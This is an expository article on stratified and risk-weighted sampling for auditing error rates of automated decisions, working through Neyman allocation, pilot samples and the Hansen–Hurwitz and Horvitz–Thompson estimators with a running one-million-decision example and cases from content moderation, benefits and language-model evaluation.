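# Stratified and risk-weighted sampling for auditing automated decisions

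## What an audit sample of automated decisions has to estimate

Many organisations use software to decide whether to pay a benefit claim, block a card payment or remove a post, decisions that clerks, analysts or moderators once made by hand. Some of these decisions are wrong, and auditors usually estimate how many by having people re-examine a sample. The simplest sample gives every decision the same chance of review. In stratified sampling, the auditor splits the decisions into groups and chooses how many to review in each. In risk-weighted sampling, a case's chance of review rises with its risk. The theory behind these methods comes from survey statistics, the study of how to learn about a large population from a small part of it.

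Under the Digital Services Act, platforms in the European Union file a record of each content moderation decision. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held about 3.8 billion such records for six months of 2026, or 21 million a day, and the platforms had labelled 43% of the decisions fully automated. That percentage is uncertain. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, cite earlier findings that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of solely automated moderation in their own reports but filed the corresponding actions in the database as not fully automated. Since February 2024, according to the European Commission, platforms have also had to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Nobody can re-examine 21 million decisions a day, so in practice platforms have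 to estimate these rates from a sample.

The review budget is the number of decisions that people can re-examine in a period. It is usually tiny compared with the decision stream, the continuing flow of decisions. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits to about 24 million people. For the latest yearly estimates, its specialist staff reviewed 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of those in payment, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). The reviews involve interviews and follow-up evidence, and analysts get the final data four to five months after the last interviews begin. The sampling problem is the same as for automated decisions, although not all of these awards are automated.

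### What the sample has to measure

The population is the set of all decisions, over a stated period, that the audit is meant to describe. The error rate is the share of them that a full review would find wrong, and it depends heavily on the choice of population. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals from Facebook and Instagram was a mistake, but those same mistakes came to fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts on the two platforms. Neither figure counts as mistakes the rule-breaking posts that the systems left up, which an audit of every decision to remove or keep a post would have to count. The removal figures have since changed little. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026.

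The estimate also depends on the period it covers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) acknowledged that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for a very short time. An average over the whole quarter would mostly hide such a spike.

An error rate counts every decision once, whatever was at stake. An impact-weighted error rate counts the money, views or other stakes attached to each decision. Write $y_i = 1$ if decision $i$ is wrong and $0$ if it is right, $v_i$ for the amount at stake, and $N$ for the number of decisions. Then

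$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i, \qquad \text{impact-weighted error rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i}.$$

If a system correctly makes 99 payments of £10 and wrongly makes one of £990, its error rate is 1% and its impact-weighted error rate is 50%. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) computes both rates for transactions that a fraud model approves without human review. The impact-weighted rate can also be the lower of the two. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 21 in every 100 claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, were overpaid, but that overpayments made up 8.5% of the money. Part of the gap arises because DWP counts only the excess in each overpaid award, not the whole award.

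To estimate either rate without relying on luck or on a theory of how errors arise, auditors draw a probability sample. In *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art*, Pfeffermann and Sverchkov state the basic requirement that every unit in the population must have a nonzero chance of entering the sample, and the statistician must know that chance for the units drawn. In an audit, this chance is a decision's inclusion probability, and it is fixed before review. It can differ between decisions because auditors can correct for the differences by giving each reviewed decision a design weight, which is one divided by its inclusion probability.

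Auditors can easily overlook the requirement that every case have a chance of selection above zero. The Department for Work and Pensions' reviews exclude state pensioners with an address abroad, so the department makes a separate adjustment for some overpayments to them. Benefits that make up around 2% of its spending have never had a specific review, and the department estimates their error rates from assumptions.

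An estimate is biased if its average, over all the samples that the sampling plan could have produced, differs from the true value. Because bias is a property of the plan, a larger sample drawn the same way may not remove it. The standard error measures how widely the estimates from those possible samples scatter. Auditors usually report it through a 95% interval, which the ONS, Britain's statistics office, calculates as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, explains in *Sampling errors and confidence intervals* that if statisticians repeated the survey many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

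### A month of one million decisions

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions in a month and reviewers have time to check 2,000. Before the review, the system gives each decision a risk score, which indicates how likely the decision is to be wrong, and the auditor uses the scores to sort the decisions into three bands.

| Band | Decisions | Share wrong | Wrong decisions | Expected reviews, equal chances | Expected errors found |
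|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900,000 | 0.2% | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3.6 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 3% | 2,700 | 180 | 5.4 |
| High | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 20 | 4.0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.65% | 6,500 | 2,000 | 13.0 |

A real auditor would know how many decisions fall in each band but not what share of them is wrong. Because this example is invented, the true error rates are known and can be used to check any sampling plan. The score is a good one, since errors are a hundred times as common in the high band as in the low band. But the low band is so large that it still holds 1,800 of the 6,500 wrong decisions, more than a quarter.

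Give every decision the same inclusion probability, 2,000 in 1,000,000 or one in 500. On average reviewers find 13 errors, and 13 divided by 2,000 is 0.65%, so the estimate has no bias. Its scatter follows from the fact that each review yields either a one or a zero. With a true error rate $p$ and $n$ reviews, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0065 \times 0.9935}{2000}} \approx 0.0018,$$

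or 0.18 percentage points. An auditor who finds exactly 13 errors would therefore report 0.65% with a 95% interval from about 0.30% to 1.00%. In decisions, that is anything from 3,000 to 10,000 wrong ones in the month.

This is a weak result for 2,000 reviews. Even if the system's true error rate had not changed, it would not be unusual to find 8 errors in one month and 18 in the next, which would raise the estimate from 0.40% to 0.90%. For its own survey, HSE does not publish estimates based on fewer than 20 sample cases, and for prevalence and incidence estimates based on fewer than 30, it advises quoting the interval in preference to the central figure. Thirteen errors would fall below both thresholds.

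The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of reviews, so halving it takes 8,000 reviews instead of 2,000, and narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.1 points takes about 24,000. The size of the population hardly matters. Reviewing 2,000 out of ten million decisions would give almost the same precision.

The table also shows that nine in ten reviews fall in the low band, where reviewers mostly confirm correct decisions, and only about 20 fall in the high band. Twenty reviews would put the high band's error rate at 20% plus or minus roughly 18 points, which is too imprecise to be much help in deciding whether the system should handle those cases. An auditor can avoid this by setting the number of reviews in each band beforehand. Statisticians have studied how to choose those numbers since 1934.

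### When the reviewer is wrong

The calculations above and below treat the reviewer's verdict as the truth. This simplification is common in research on human review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) assumes a perfect reviewer, and *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an auditor who looks at a wrong decision always corrects it.

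Reviewers make mistakes that no choice of sample can remove. The ONS classes inaccurate answers and processing mistakes as non-sampling errors, which would remain even if a survey covered the entire population. Suppose that reviewers in the example catch every wrong decision but also wrongly flag 1% of the correct ones. In 2,000 equal-chance reviews, they would flag about 20 correct decisions in addition to the 13 real errors, and the measured rate would average 1.64% instead of 0.65%. Reviewing all one million decisions would eliminate sampling error but still give 1.64%. The usual 95% interval does not account for reviewers' mistakes because it reflects only sampling variability.

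False alarms inflate the measured rate so much because wrong decisions are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the effect for labels from language models, but the algebra holds for any labeller. If the true rate is $\theta$, and the labeller recognises a share $r$ of true cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the measured rate is $r\theta + f(1-\theta)$. Relative to the true rate, missed cases lower the result by a fixed share, $1-r$, while false alarms raise it by about $f/\theta$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ falls.

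The measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affect how people label the samples.

An auditor who knows $r$ and $f$ can correct the measured rate by subtracting $f$ and dividing by $r - f$. In the example, subtracting 1% from 1.64% and dividing by 0.99 gives back 0.65%. Learning $r$ and $f$ is difficult because it takes trustworthy labels from another source. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, human error adds another layer of measurement with its own uncertainty.

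Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, in which two people may label the same item and a third settles any disagreement. If every decision in the example needed two readers, the same staff time would cover only 1,000 decisions and the standard error would rise to 0.25 points. Improving reviewer quality and enlarging the sample therefore draw on the same budget, but they address separate problems.

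### Measuring errors and catching them

Organisations also review decisions to correct wrong ones. This aim conflicts with measurement, and large public bodies often assign the two to different people. DWP draws a representative sample to estimate fraud and error across the benefit system, while its investigators pick individual cases using referrals, risk indicators and intelligence. The department warns against comparing the two sets of figures directly. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, has a similar split. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes targeted audits by recovery audit contractors and a separate testing programme that measures the rate of improper payments. That rate was 6.55% for traditional Medicare in fiscal year 2025.

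In the running example, finding errors and estimating the error rate call for very different samples. Reviewers who took all 2,000 cases from the high band would find about 400 wrong decisions, compared with 13 if every decision had an equal chance of selection. That is plainly the better use of the month for the people affected by the decisions, but it fails as a measurement. The error rate among the reviewed cases would be 20%, about thirty times the true rate, and the other 990,000 decisions, which include 4,500 errors, would have no chance of review.

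Much recent work on language models aims to catch errors. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) rank a model's answers to mathematics problems by how likely they are to be wrong and send the top 5% for review. They compare rankings based on the model's own judgment of its answers with rankings from a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the classifier's 5% contained 48.7% of all the wrong answers, compared with 26.3% for the model's own judgment. For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder MATH set, the classifier's 5% contained only 10.1% of the wrong answers, but that is about the most any 5% selection could contain, because nearly half of all the model's answers were wrong.

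Gulati and Wunder also derive an exact relation between the errors caught and the errors left behind. If the overall error rate is $\pi_0$, reviewers examine a share $b$ of the decisions, and those reviews catch a share $R$ of the errors, then the error rate among the unreviewed decisions is

$$\pi_0\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}.$$

In the running example, taking 2,000 cases from the high band gives $b = 0.002$ and $R = 400/6{,}500$, or about 6%. The error rate among the unreviewed decisions is then 0.61%, slightly below the original 0.65%. Even well-aimed review barely lowers the error rate with so small a budget, so someone still needs to know what that rate is. The formula cannot provide it by itself, because it takes $\pi_0$ as an input. Gulati and Wunder could compute $\pi_0$ from an answer key for every problem, but an organisation that reviews only its most suspicious cases has nothing equivalent.

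Some designs pursue both aims. Gibbs and colleagues send every decision below a confidence threshold to an expert and spot-check the rest with a small, known probability, which can still reveal errors among the confident decisions. Deng likewise has analysts audit payments at random, including those the system would have approved or blocked by itself. Each audit of such a payment uses analyst time that could have gone to a doubtful one. In Deng's simulations, auditing too little delayed the evidence needed to justify automation, and auditing heavily eventually increased the total workload.

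## Dividing reviews among strata, from 1934

Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician, worked out how many cases to draw from each part of a population while advising on a survey of Poland's working class. He presented the answer to the Royal Statistical Society in London as *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). Many statisticians then considered random selection about as good as purposive selection, which meant deliberately picking cases so that the sample's averages matched known averages for the population.

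*Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* (Fienberg and Tanur, 1996) describes a sample that Neyman criticized. Two Italian statisticians, Gini and Galvani, wanted to keep a sample of the 1921 census records before most of them were thrown away. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample matched the country on seven characteristics, then found that it differed substantially on others. An auditor who hand-picks decisions to match the month's average payment and customer age runs the same risk, since a match on those is little evidence that the sample has the same error rate as the month's decisions. Neyman showed that estimates from such a sample are generally biased unless the quantity of interest is linearly related to the matched characteristics. When he plotted average income against the birth rate across the Italian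 districts, the relationship was far from linear.

Random selection within strata (non-overlapping groups, such as the three risk bands in the running example) needs no such assumption. Arthur Bowley, who had written the main theoretical treatment of survey sampling, considered only proportional samples, which take the same fraction of every stratum. Neyman dropped that restriction. If the auditor draws some cases at random from every stratum, the estimate stays unbiased however much the sampling rates differ. Neyman also derived the rates that make the estimate most precise. The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow had published that result in 1923, as Neyman acknowledged in 1952, but Neyman's paper turned the mathematics into workable survey plans.

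### The stratified estimate and its variance

Let stratum $h$ hold $N_h$ of the $N$ decisions, a share $W_h = N_h/N$. Reviewers check $n_h$ of them, drawn at random, and find that a share $\hat p_h$ is wrong. The stratified estimate of the error rate is

$$\hat p_{\text{st}} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h .$$

On average, each $\hat p_h$ equals the stratum's true error rate $p_h$, so the weighted sum averages to $\sum_h W_h p_h$, the error rate of the population. This holds however the reviews are divided, provided every stratum gets at least one. Each reviewed decision in stratum $h$ has a design weight of $N_h/n_h$.

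The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

$$V = \sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad S_h^2 \approx p_h(1-p_h),$$

where $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes within the stratum. The term in brackets is close to one when reviewers see only a few per cent of a stratum, and the calculations below leave it out.

This formula includes only the variation inside each stratum. Differences between strata add nothing to it, because the auditor fixes each stratum's weight instead of leaving it to chance. If every decision in a stratum had the same outcome, a single review would show the outcome for the whole stratum. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, notes that an auditor needs at least two reviews per stratum to estimate the variance from the sample.

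### How many reviews each stratum should get

An allocation is a division of the review budget among the strata. Suppose that a review in stratum $h$ costs $c_h$, so that the total cost is $C = \sum_h c_h n_h$. Cochran finds the best allocation by multiplying variance by cost and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$V \times C = \left(\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}\right)\left(\sum_h c_h n_h\right) \;\ge\; \left(\sum_h W_h S_h \sqrt{c_h}\right)^2 .$$

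The right-hand side does not depend on the $n_h$, so no allocation can do better than it. The two sides are equal exactly when

$$n_h \;\propto\; \frac{N_h S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}} .$$

If all reviews cost the same, each stratum's number of reviews is proportional to its size times its standard deviation. This is Neyman allocation, and with $n$ reviews in total the variance of the estimate is $\left(\sum_h W_h S_h\right)^2/n$.

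In the running example, the standard deviations are 0.045 in the low band, 0.171 in the middle band and 0.4 in the high band. Dividing 2,000 reviews in proportion to each band's size times its standard deviation gives about 1,350 reviews for the low band, 516 for the middle and 134 for the high.

| Allocation of 2,000 reviews | Low | Middle | High | Standard error (points) | Expected errors found | Equal-chance reviews with the same precision |
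|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, no strata | about 1,800 | about 180 | about 20 | 0.180 | 13 | 2,000 |
| Proportional | 1,800 | 180 | 20 | 0.173 | 13 | 2,150 |
| Equal three-way split | 667 | 667 | 667 | 0.167 | 155 | 2,300 |
| Neyman | 1,350 | 516 | 134 | 0.133 | 45 | 3,640 |

Neyman allocation gives the same precision as 1.8 times as many equal-chance reviews. The 95% interval shrinks from 0.30–1.00% to about 0.39–0.91%, and reviewers find more than three times as many errors. Proportional allocation barely helps, because it only removes the chance variation in how many reviews fall in each band, and when errors are rare, almost all the variation is within the bands. Under proportional allocation, one more review in the high band reduces the variance about 80 times as much as one more in the low band. Moving reviews from the low band to the high band therefore reduces the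 variance until an extra review would help equally in either.

Neyman allocation samples the high band only nine times as heavily as the low band, one decision in 75 against one in 667, although the high band's error rate is a hundred times higher. For rare errors, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the error rate, so the sampling rate should rise with the square root of the risk.

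Suppose reviewers find 3 errors in the low band, 15 in the middle and 27 in the high band. The raw share is 45 in 2,000, or 2.25%, which is more than three times the true rate because the sample is deliberately full of risky cases. The stratified estimate is

$$0.9\times\frac{3}{1350} + 0.09\times\frac{15}{516} + 0.01\times\frac{27}{134} \approx 0.66\% .$$

Each error found in the low band adds 0.067 points to this estimate, while each one found in the high band adds less than 0.01. Two thirds of the remaining variance comes from the low band. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, had the same problem when auditing 35,618 job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not remote. The model rarely flagged a posting wrongly, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. Checking only the flagged postings would have shown high precision and none of these misses, which were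 among the far more numerous unflagged postings. The audit's uncertainty came mainly from the largest unflagged stratum, where one reading could represent 300 postings.

The low band is worth sampling because it contains 1,800 wrong decisions. Neyman discussed a similar case, in which 5% of people in one stratum were workers and 60% in another. He advised against dropping the sparse stratum because it might contain as many workers in total as the dense one, and they might live in different circumstances.

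When review times differ, the best allocation divides each stratum's Neyman share by the square root of its time per review. If a high-band case takes four times as long to review as any other, this halves the number of high-band reviews relative to the rest. With staff time for 2,000 ordinary reviews, the auditor would review about 1,265, 483 and 63 cases, for a standard error of 0.142 points. Keeping Neyman's proportions despite the longer reviews would give 0.146.

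### Wrong guesses and weak strata

In practice the allocation rests on guesses about the error rates. Fortunately, the variance is not very sensitive to them. If $n_h^*$ is the best number of reviews for a stratum and $n_h$ is the number the auditor actually uses, the variance exceeds its minimum by the fraction

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h \frac{(n_h-n_h^*)^2}{n_h}.$$

Because the differences are squared, small mistakes raise the standard error very little. Suppose the auditor guesses error rates of 0.1%, 5% and 30% when the true rates are 0.2%, 3% and 20%. The resulting allocation of about 1,081, 745 and 174 reviews is clearly wrong, but the standard error rises only from 0.133 to 0.138 percentage points.

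The larger danger is a score that does not separate good decisions from bad ones. If all three bands had an error rate of 0.65%, every stratum would have the same standard deviation, so Neyman allocation would be the same as proportional allocation and neither would improve on equal chances. Partial separation helps only a little. With error rates of 0.5%, 1.5% and 6.5%, the best allocation has a standard error of 0.172 points and saves only about 8% of the reviews, even though errors are thirteen times as common in the high band as in the low band.

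A wrong adjustment can also make an estimate less precise. If an auditor trusted the score and used 1,350, 516 and 134 reviews when the bands had identical error rates, the standard error would be 0.200 points, worse than with equal chances. Neyman gave the same warning and concluded that proportional allocation was the best general advice when investigators did not yet know what they would be measuring. The warning applies to audits that estimate several things at once, because an allocation that suits the overall error rate may be poor for the impact-weighted rate or for one type of mistake.

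An equal split among strata can be more or less precise than proportional allocation. It is more precise in the running example and in a classic illustration from Cochran, who estimates the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. With the 16 largest cities in one stratum and the other 48 in another, the standard error is about 2.4 million people for a simple random sample, 1.4 million for a proportional one and 1.0 million for 12 cities from each stratum. Populations vary so much more among the large cities that stratum size times standard deviation is almost the same for the two strata, so 12 and 12 happens to be very nearly the Neyman allocation, though an equal split won't always be.

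*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for human reviews that supplement a language model's ratings. Varying the rate of human review saves most when the model predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others.

### Where to draw the boundaries

Auditors sometimes take their strata from an organisation's structure, such as its products or regions, and may want separate results for each. If they stratify by a continuous risk score, they must choose the boundaries between strata. Tore Dalenius derived equations for the best boundaries in 1950, but they were awkward to solve. In 1959 he and Joseph Hodges proposed a shortcut that statisticians still use. The auditor divides the score into many narrow classes, counts the decisions in each, takes the square root of each count, and places the boundaries so that the roots add up to about the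 same total in every stratum.

Suppose a month's scores run from 0 to 1, and successive tenths of the range hold 640,000, 160,000, 90,000, 40,000, 25,000, 16,000, 10,000, 9,000, 6,400 and 3,600 decisions. The square roots of these counts sum to about 2,320, so the roots in each of three strata should sum to about 773. The lowest tenth, with a root of 800, forms the first stratum. The next two tenths, with roots of 400 and 300, form the second, and the remaining seven, whose roots sum to 819, form the third. The strata therefore hold 640,000, 250,000 and 110,000 decisions.

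The result depends on the number of narrow classes at the start, and *A Procedure for Stratification by an Extended Ekman Rule* notes that no theory gives the best number. It adds that this may not matter much in practice, because the variance usually changes little near the best boundaries.

A more serious limitation for error audits is that the shortcut uses only the distribution of the scores. It works best when the score closely tracks the quantity being measured, as last year's sales track this year's. A review gives only a yes or a no, and two decisions with the same score can easily have different outcomes. For rare errors, it is more useful to put boundaries where the expected error rate changes most, relative to its level, among large numbers of decisions. In the running example, the boundary that separates the 900,000 safest decisions reduces the standard error much more than the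 one around the 10,000 riskiest, which attracts the most attention. Merging the low and middle bands raises the best achievable standard error from 0.133 to 0.158 points, while merging the middle and high bands raises it only to 0.137.

### Stratifying by a model's stated confidence

Many language models can state their confidence in an answer, which gives auditors a ready-made risk score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026) tests strata based on these scores. Ten models answered up to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and rated the chance that each answer was correct from 1 to 100. The researchers grouped the answers into five confidence bands and merged any band with fewer than 25 answers into its neighbour. Because the test has an answer key, they could simulate an audit 5,000 times for each combination of budget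 and allocation and compare the estimates with the true accuracy.

The audits covered GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that answered 80.54% of the questions correctly. With 200 reviewed answers, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 points for an equal split among the bands, 2.46 for proportional allocation and 2.41 for a Neyman allocation that used the true error rates. By the usual formula, 200 equal-chance reviews would have given an error of about 2.8 points. An auditor without strata would have needed around 250 reviews to match proportional allocation, which therefore saved about a fifth of the labels. The equal split was only as precise as about 75 equal-chance reviews, because most of its reviews went to bands that held few answers.

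In the GPT-5.5 audit, allocating reviews with perfect knowledge of the error rates gave a standard error only 0.05 points lower than proportional allocation did. The reduction in the running example was 0.04 points, but from a far smaller standard error. Neyman allocation removes about 41% of the variance of a proportional sample in the example and about 4% in the audit. Wrong answers were common in the audit, at nearly 20%, and standard deviations differ little between groups with common errors. A group with a 20% error rate has a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for a group with a 50% error rate. Most answers also fell in one or two confidence bands, which left little room to shift reviews.

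The estimates had almost no bias even though several models were strongly overconfident, because the auditor used stated confidence only to form groups and sampled at random within each. Overconfidence can still make the groups less useful. On MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images, all eight models were overconfident. They answered between 27.2% and 63.5% of the questions correctly, and in the worst case average confidence exceeded accuracy by 59.6 points. That model's average stated confidence must have been at least 87% while most of its answers were wrong, so a "high confidence" group would have contained a large share of its errors.

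*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also argues for proportional allocation when nothing is known about the error rates. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large sampling error whatever those rates are, and proportional allocation makes that limit as tight as possible. But the guarantee is too loose for rare errors. With 2,000 reviews and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 3 percentage points, even when the true rate is only 0.65%.

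### Pilots, and strata that show no errors

The usual way to learn the error rates is a pilot, a small first round of reviews. Neyman's Polish survey used a preliminary sample of 235 groups of people to study the variation within strata before drawing the main sample of 1,621. When errors are rare, a small pilot can miss them all. Ten reviews in the low band would find no errors 98% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and Neyman's formula would assign no further reviews to that band, even though it contains 900,000 decisions.

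*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* avoids this by adding half an error and half a correct answer to each stratum's pilot results. A stratum with no errors in ten reviews is then assigned an error rate of $0.5/11$, or 4.5%. This correction is safe but crude, and it can lose most of the gain over proportional allocation. If the low and middle bands both showed no errors and the high band showed two, the remaining 1,970 reviews would split into about 1,755, 176 and 39, and the standard error would be 0.164 points.

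Research on experiments has examined the same difficulty, since an experimenter divides subjects between treatment and control much as an auditor divides reviews among strata. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that an allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an even split when the groups vary by similar amounts, or when outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variation. Rare errors have high kurtosis. It is about 500 for a yes-or-no outcome with a 0.2% error rate, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

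*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) reports simulations based on real field experiments. In a stratified design with a pilot of 30, treating the pilot's estimates as exact raised the variance by as much as 72% above the ideal, whereas a balanced assignment that ignored the pilot raised it by at most 5.59%. Yamin proposes a cautious rule that computes a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints. A small pilot gives wide intervals, so the allocation stays close to balanced, while a large one moves it most of the way to Neyman's allocation. For a study of $n$ observations, Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly $n^{2/3}$, which is about 160 when $n$ is 2,000. Even that would be small for the audit, because spreading it evenly over three bands gives 53 reviews each, and the 53 in the low band would have a 90% chance of showing no error.

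An organisation that audits every month can get a better guess from its own past results. Six months of Neyman allocation would yield about 8,100 low-band reviews and 16 errors, enough for a usable guess at that band's error rate if the system has not changed much. An allocation based on earlier months is also fixed before the new sample is drawn, so it cannot bias the new estimate.

Reusing a pilot from the same month takes more care. If the pilot happens to find few errors in a stratum, that stratum gets few further reviews and the low result keeps much of its weight, whereas extra reviews dilute a result that is high by chance. A simple average of all the reviews will therefore tend to understate a low error rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* removes this bias by counting the pilot cases as known and using only the second round to estimate the rest of the stratum. Some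 newer methods, such as *TS-Neyman* (2026), keep updating the allocation throughout the audit.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested whether such refinements are worthwhile when people evaluate AI outputs. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within strata defined by an automatic score. Blending allocations learned from a pilot with ones based on scores alone improved the estimates for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight configurations with human preference data. For the question-answering systems, nominal 95% intervals that pooled the pilot with the later reviews contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Unequal allocation sometimes made estimates worse because it assigned too few reviews to strata where the scores were confident but human judgments varied widely. Their advice is most applicable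 where both outcomes are common, as they usually are when people choose between two responses. Proportional allocation loses much more precision when errors are rare and the score has a good record.

Finding no errors in a stratum also causes trouble when the auditor reports the result. Under Neyman allocation in the running example, the 1,350 low-band reviews will show no errors in about 7% of months. If the results in the other bands exactly match their expected values, the estimate in such a month is 0.47%. Because the low band appears to have no variance, the calculated 95% interval is at its narrowest, running from 0.32% to 0.62%, and excludes the true rate of 0.65%.

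If a stratum's true error rate were above $3/n_h$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n_h$ reviews would be below 5%. For 1,350 reviews, $3/n_h$ is 0.22%, so the low band could still contain about 2,000 wrong decisions even if reviewers found none.

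## Giving every decision its own chance of review, from 1943

Stratified sampling gives every decision in a stratum the same chance of review. A risk score usually takes many values, so an auditor who divides it into three bands may treat a decision with a 1% chance of being wrong the same as one with a 6% chance. In 1943 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, showed how to give each unit in a population its own chance of selection and still estimate the total without bias. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, credits them with the idea that a sampled unit should count for more if units of its type were less likely to be selected.

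Hansen and Hurwitz drew their samples with replacement, which means that the same unit can come up twice. Suppose that an auditor makes $m$ separate draws and that each draw picks decision $i$ with probability $q_i$, where the $q_i$ add up to one. As before, $y_i$ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the total $Y=\sum_i y_i$ is the number of wrong decisions. If the $k$-th draw picks decision $i_k$, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator and its variance are

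$$\hat Y_{\text{HH}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{y_{i_k}}{q_{i_k}}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat Y_{\text{HH}}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\left(\frac{y_i}{q_i}-Y\right)^2 .$$

A single draw gives $y_i/q_i$ with probability $q_i$, so its expected value is $\sum_i q_i\,(y_i/q_i) = Y$. The mean of $m$ such draws has the same expected value.

If the chances were exactly proportional to the $y_i$, every draw would give exactly $Y$ and the variance would be zero. Nobody knows the $y_i$ beforehand, but a quantity such as a firm's sales can be roughly proportional to a known size, such as last year's sales or the number of employees. This is the reason for probability-proportional-to-size sampling, which sets the chance of selection in proportion to a known size. Financial auditors later applied it to sums of money. Errors have no such size, and although the risk score is the nearest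 substitute, setting the chances in proportion to it is a mistake.

Sampling with replacement can waste a review by selecting the same decision twice, but this matters little in a large population. In 2,000 equal-chance draws from one million decisions, about two pairs of draws would pick the same decision. According to *Unequal probability sampling*, a course text, most standard statistical packages use the simple Hansen–Hurwitz variance formula as an approximation even for samples drawn without replacement. Sampling without replacement reduces variance more when the sample is a large share of the population. Hartley and Rao (1962), in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement*, derived the variance for one procedure of this kind and demonstrated the reduction.

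### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Horvitz and Thompson published a general method for sampling without replacement in 1952. Narain had developed the same theory a year earlier, and some statisticians add his name to the estimator. Horvitz and Thompson also proposed two ways of drawing the sample, which they admitted were of limited use, but their estimator works with any way of drawing it. If $\pi_i$ is the inclusion probability of decision $i$ and $S$ is the sample, then

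$$\hat Y = \sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} .$$

Each wrong decision that reviewers find counts as $1/\pi_i$ wrong decisions, its design weight. Dividing the sum of these weights by $N$ gives the estimated error rate. When $\pi_i = n_h/N_h$ for every decision in stratum $h$, the formula reduces to the stratified estimate. *Learning from Survey Training Samples* (Clémençon, Bertail and Papa, 2019) applies the same formula to the error rate of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories.

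The proof that the estimator is unbiased takes a few lines. It uses a device that Cornfield (1944), in *On samples from finite populations*, had recommended for such problems. Let $I_i$ be 1 if decision $i$ is in the sample and 0 if it is not. The sum over the sample then becomes a sum over the whole population, in which only the $I_i$ are random:

$$\hat Y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(\hat Y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{E}(I_i)\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = Y .$$

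The proof requires every $\pi_i$ to be above zero, because otherwise the division is impossible. It holds for any risk score, even if selecting one decision makes another more or less likely to enter the sample.

That does matter for the variance. Write $\pi_{ij}$ for the joint inclusion probability, the chance that decisions $i$ and $j$ both enter the sample. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y) = \sum_{i}\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}\,y_i^2 \;+\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\pi_{ij}-\pi_i\pi_j}{\pi_i\pi_j}\,y_i y_j .$$

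Correct decisions have $y_i=0$ and contribute nothing to either sum. In the first sum, a wrong decision contributes more when its chance of review is smaller. The double sum covers pairs of wrong decisions and is negative if selecting one makes the other less likely to be selected, as happens when the sample size is fixed.

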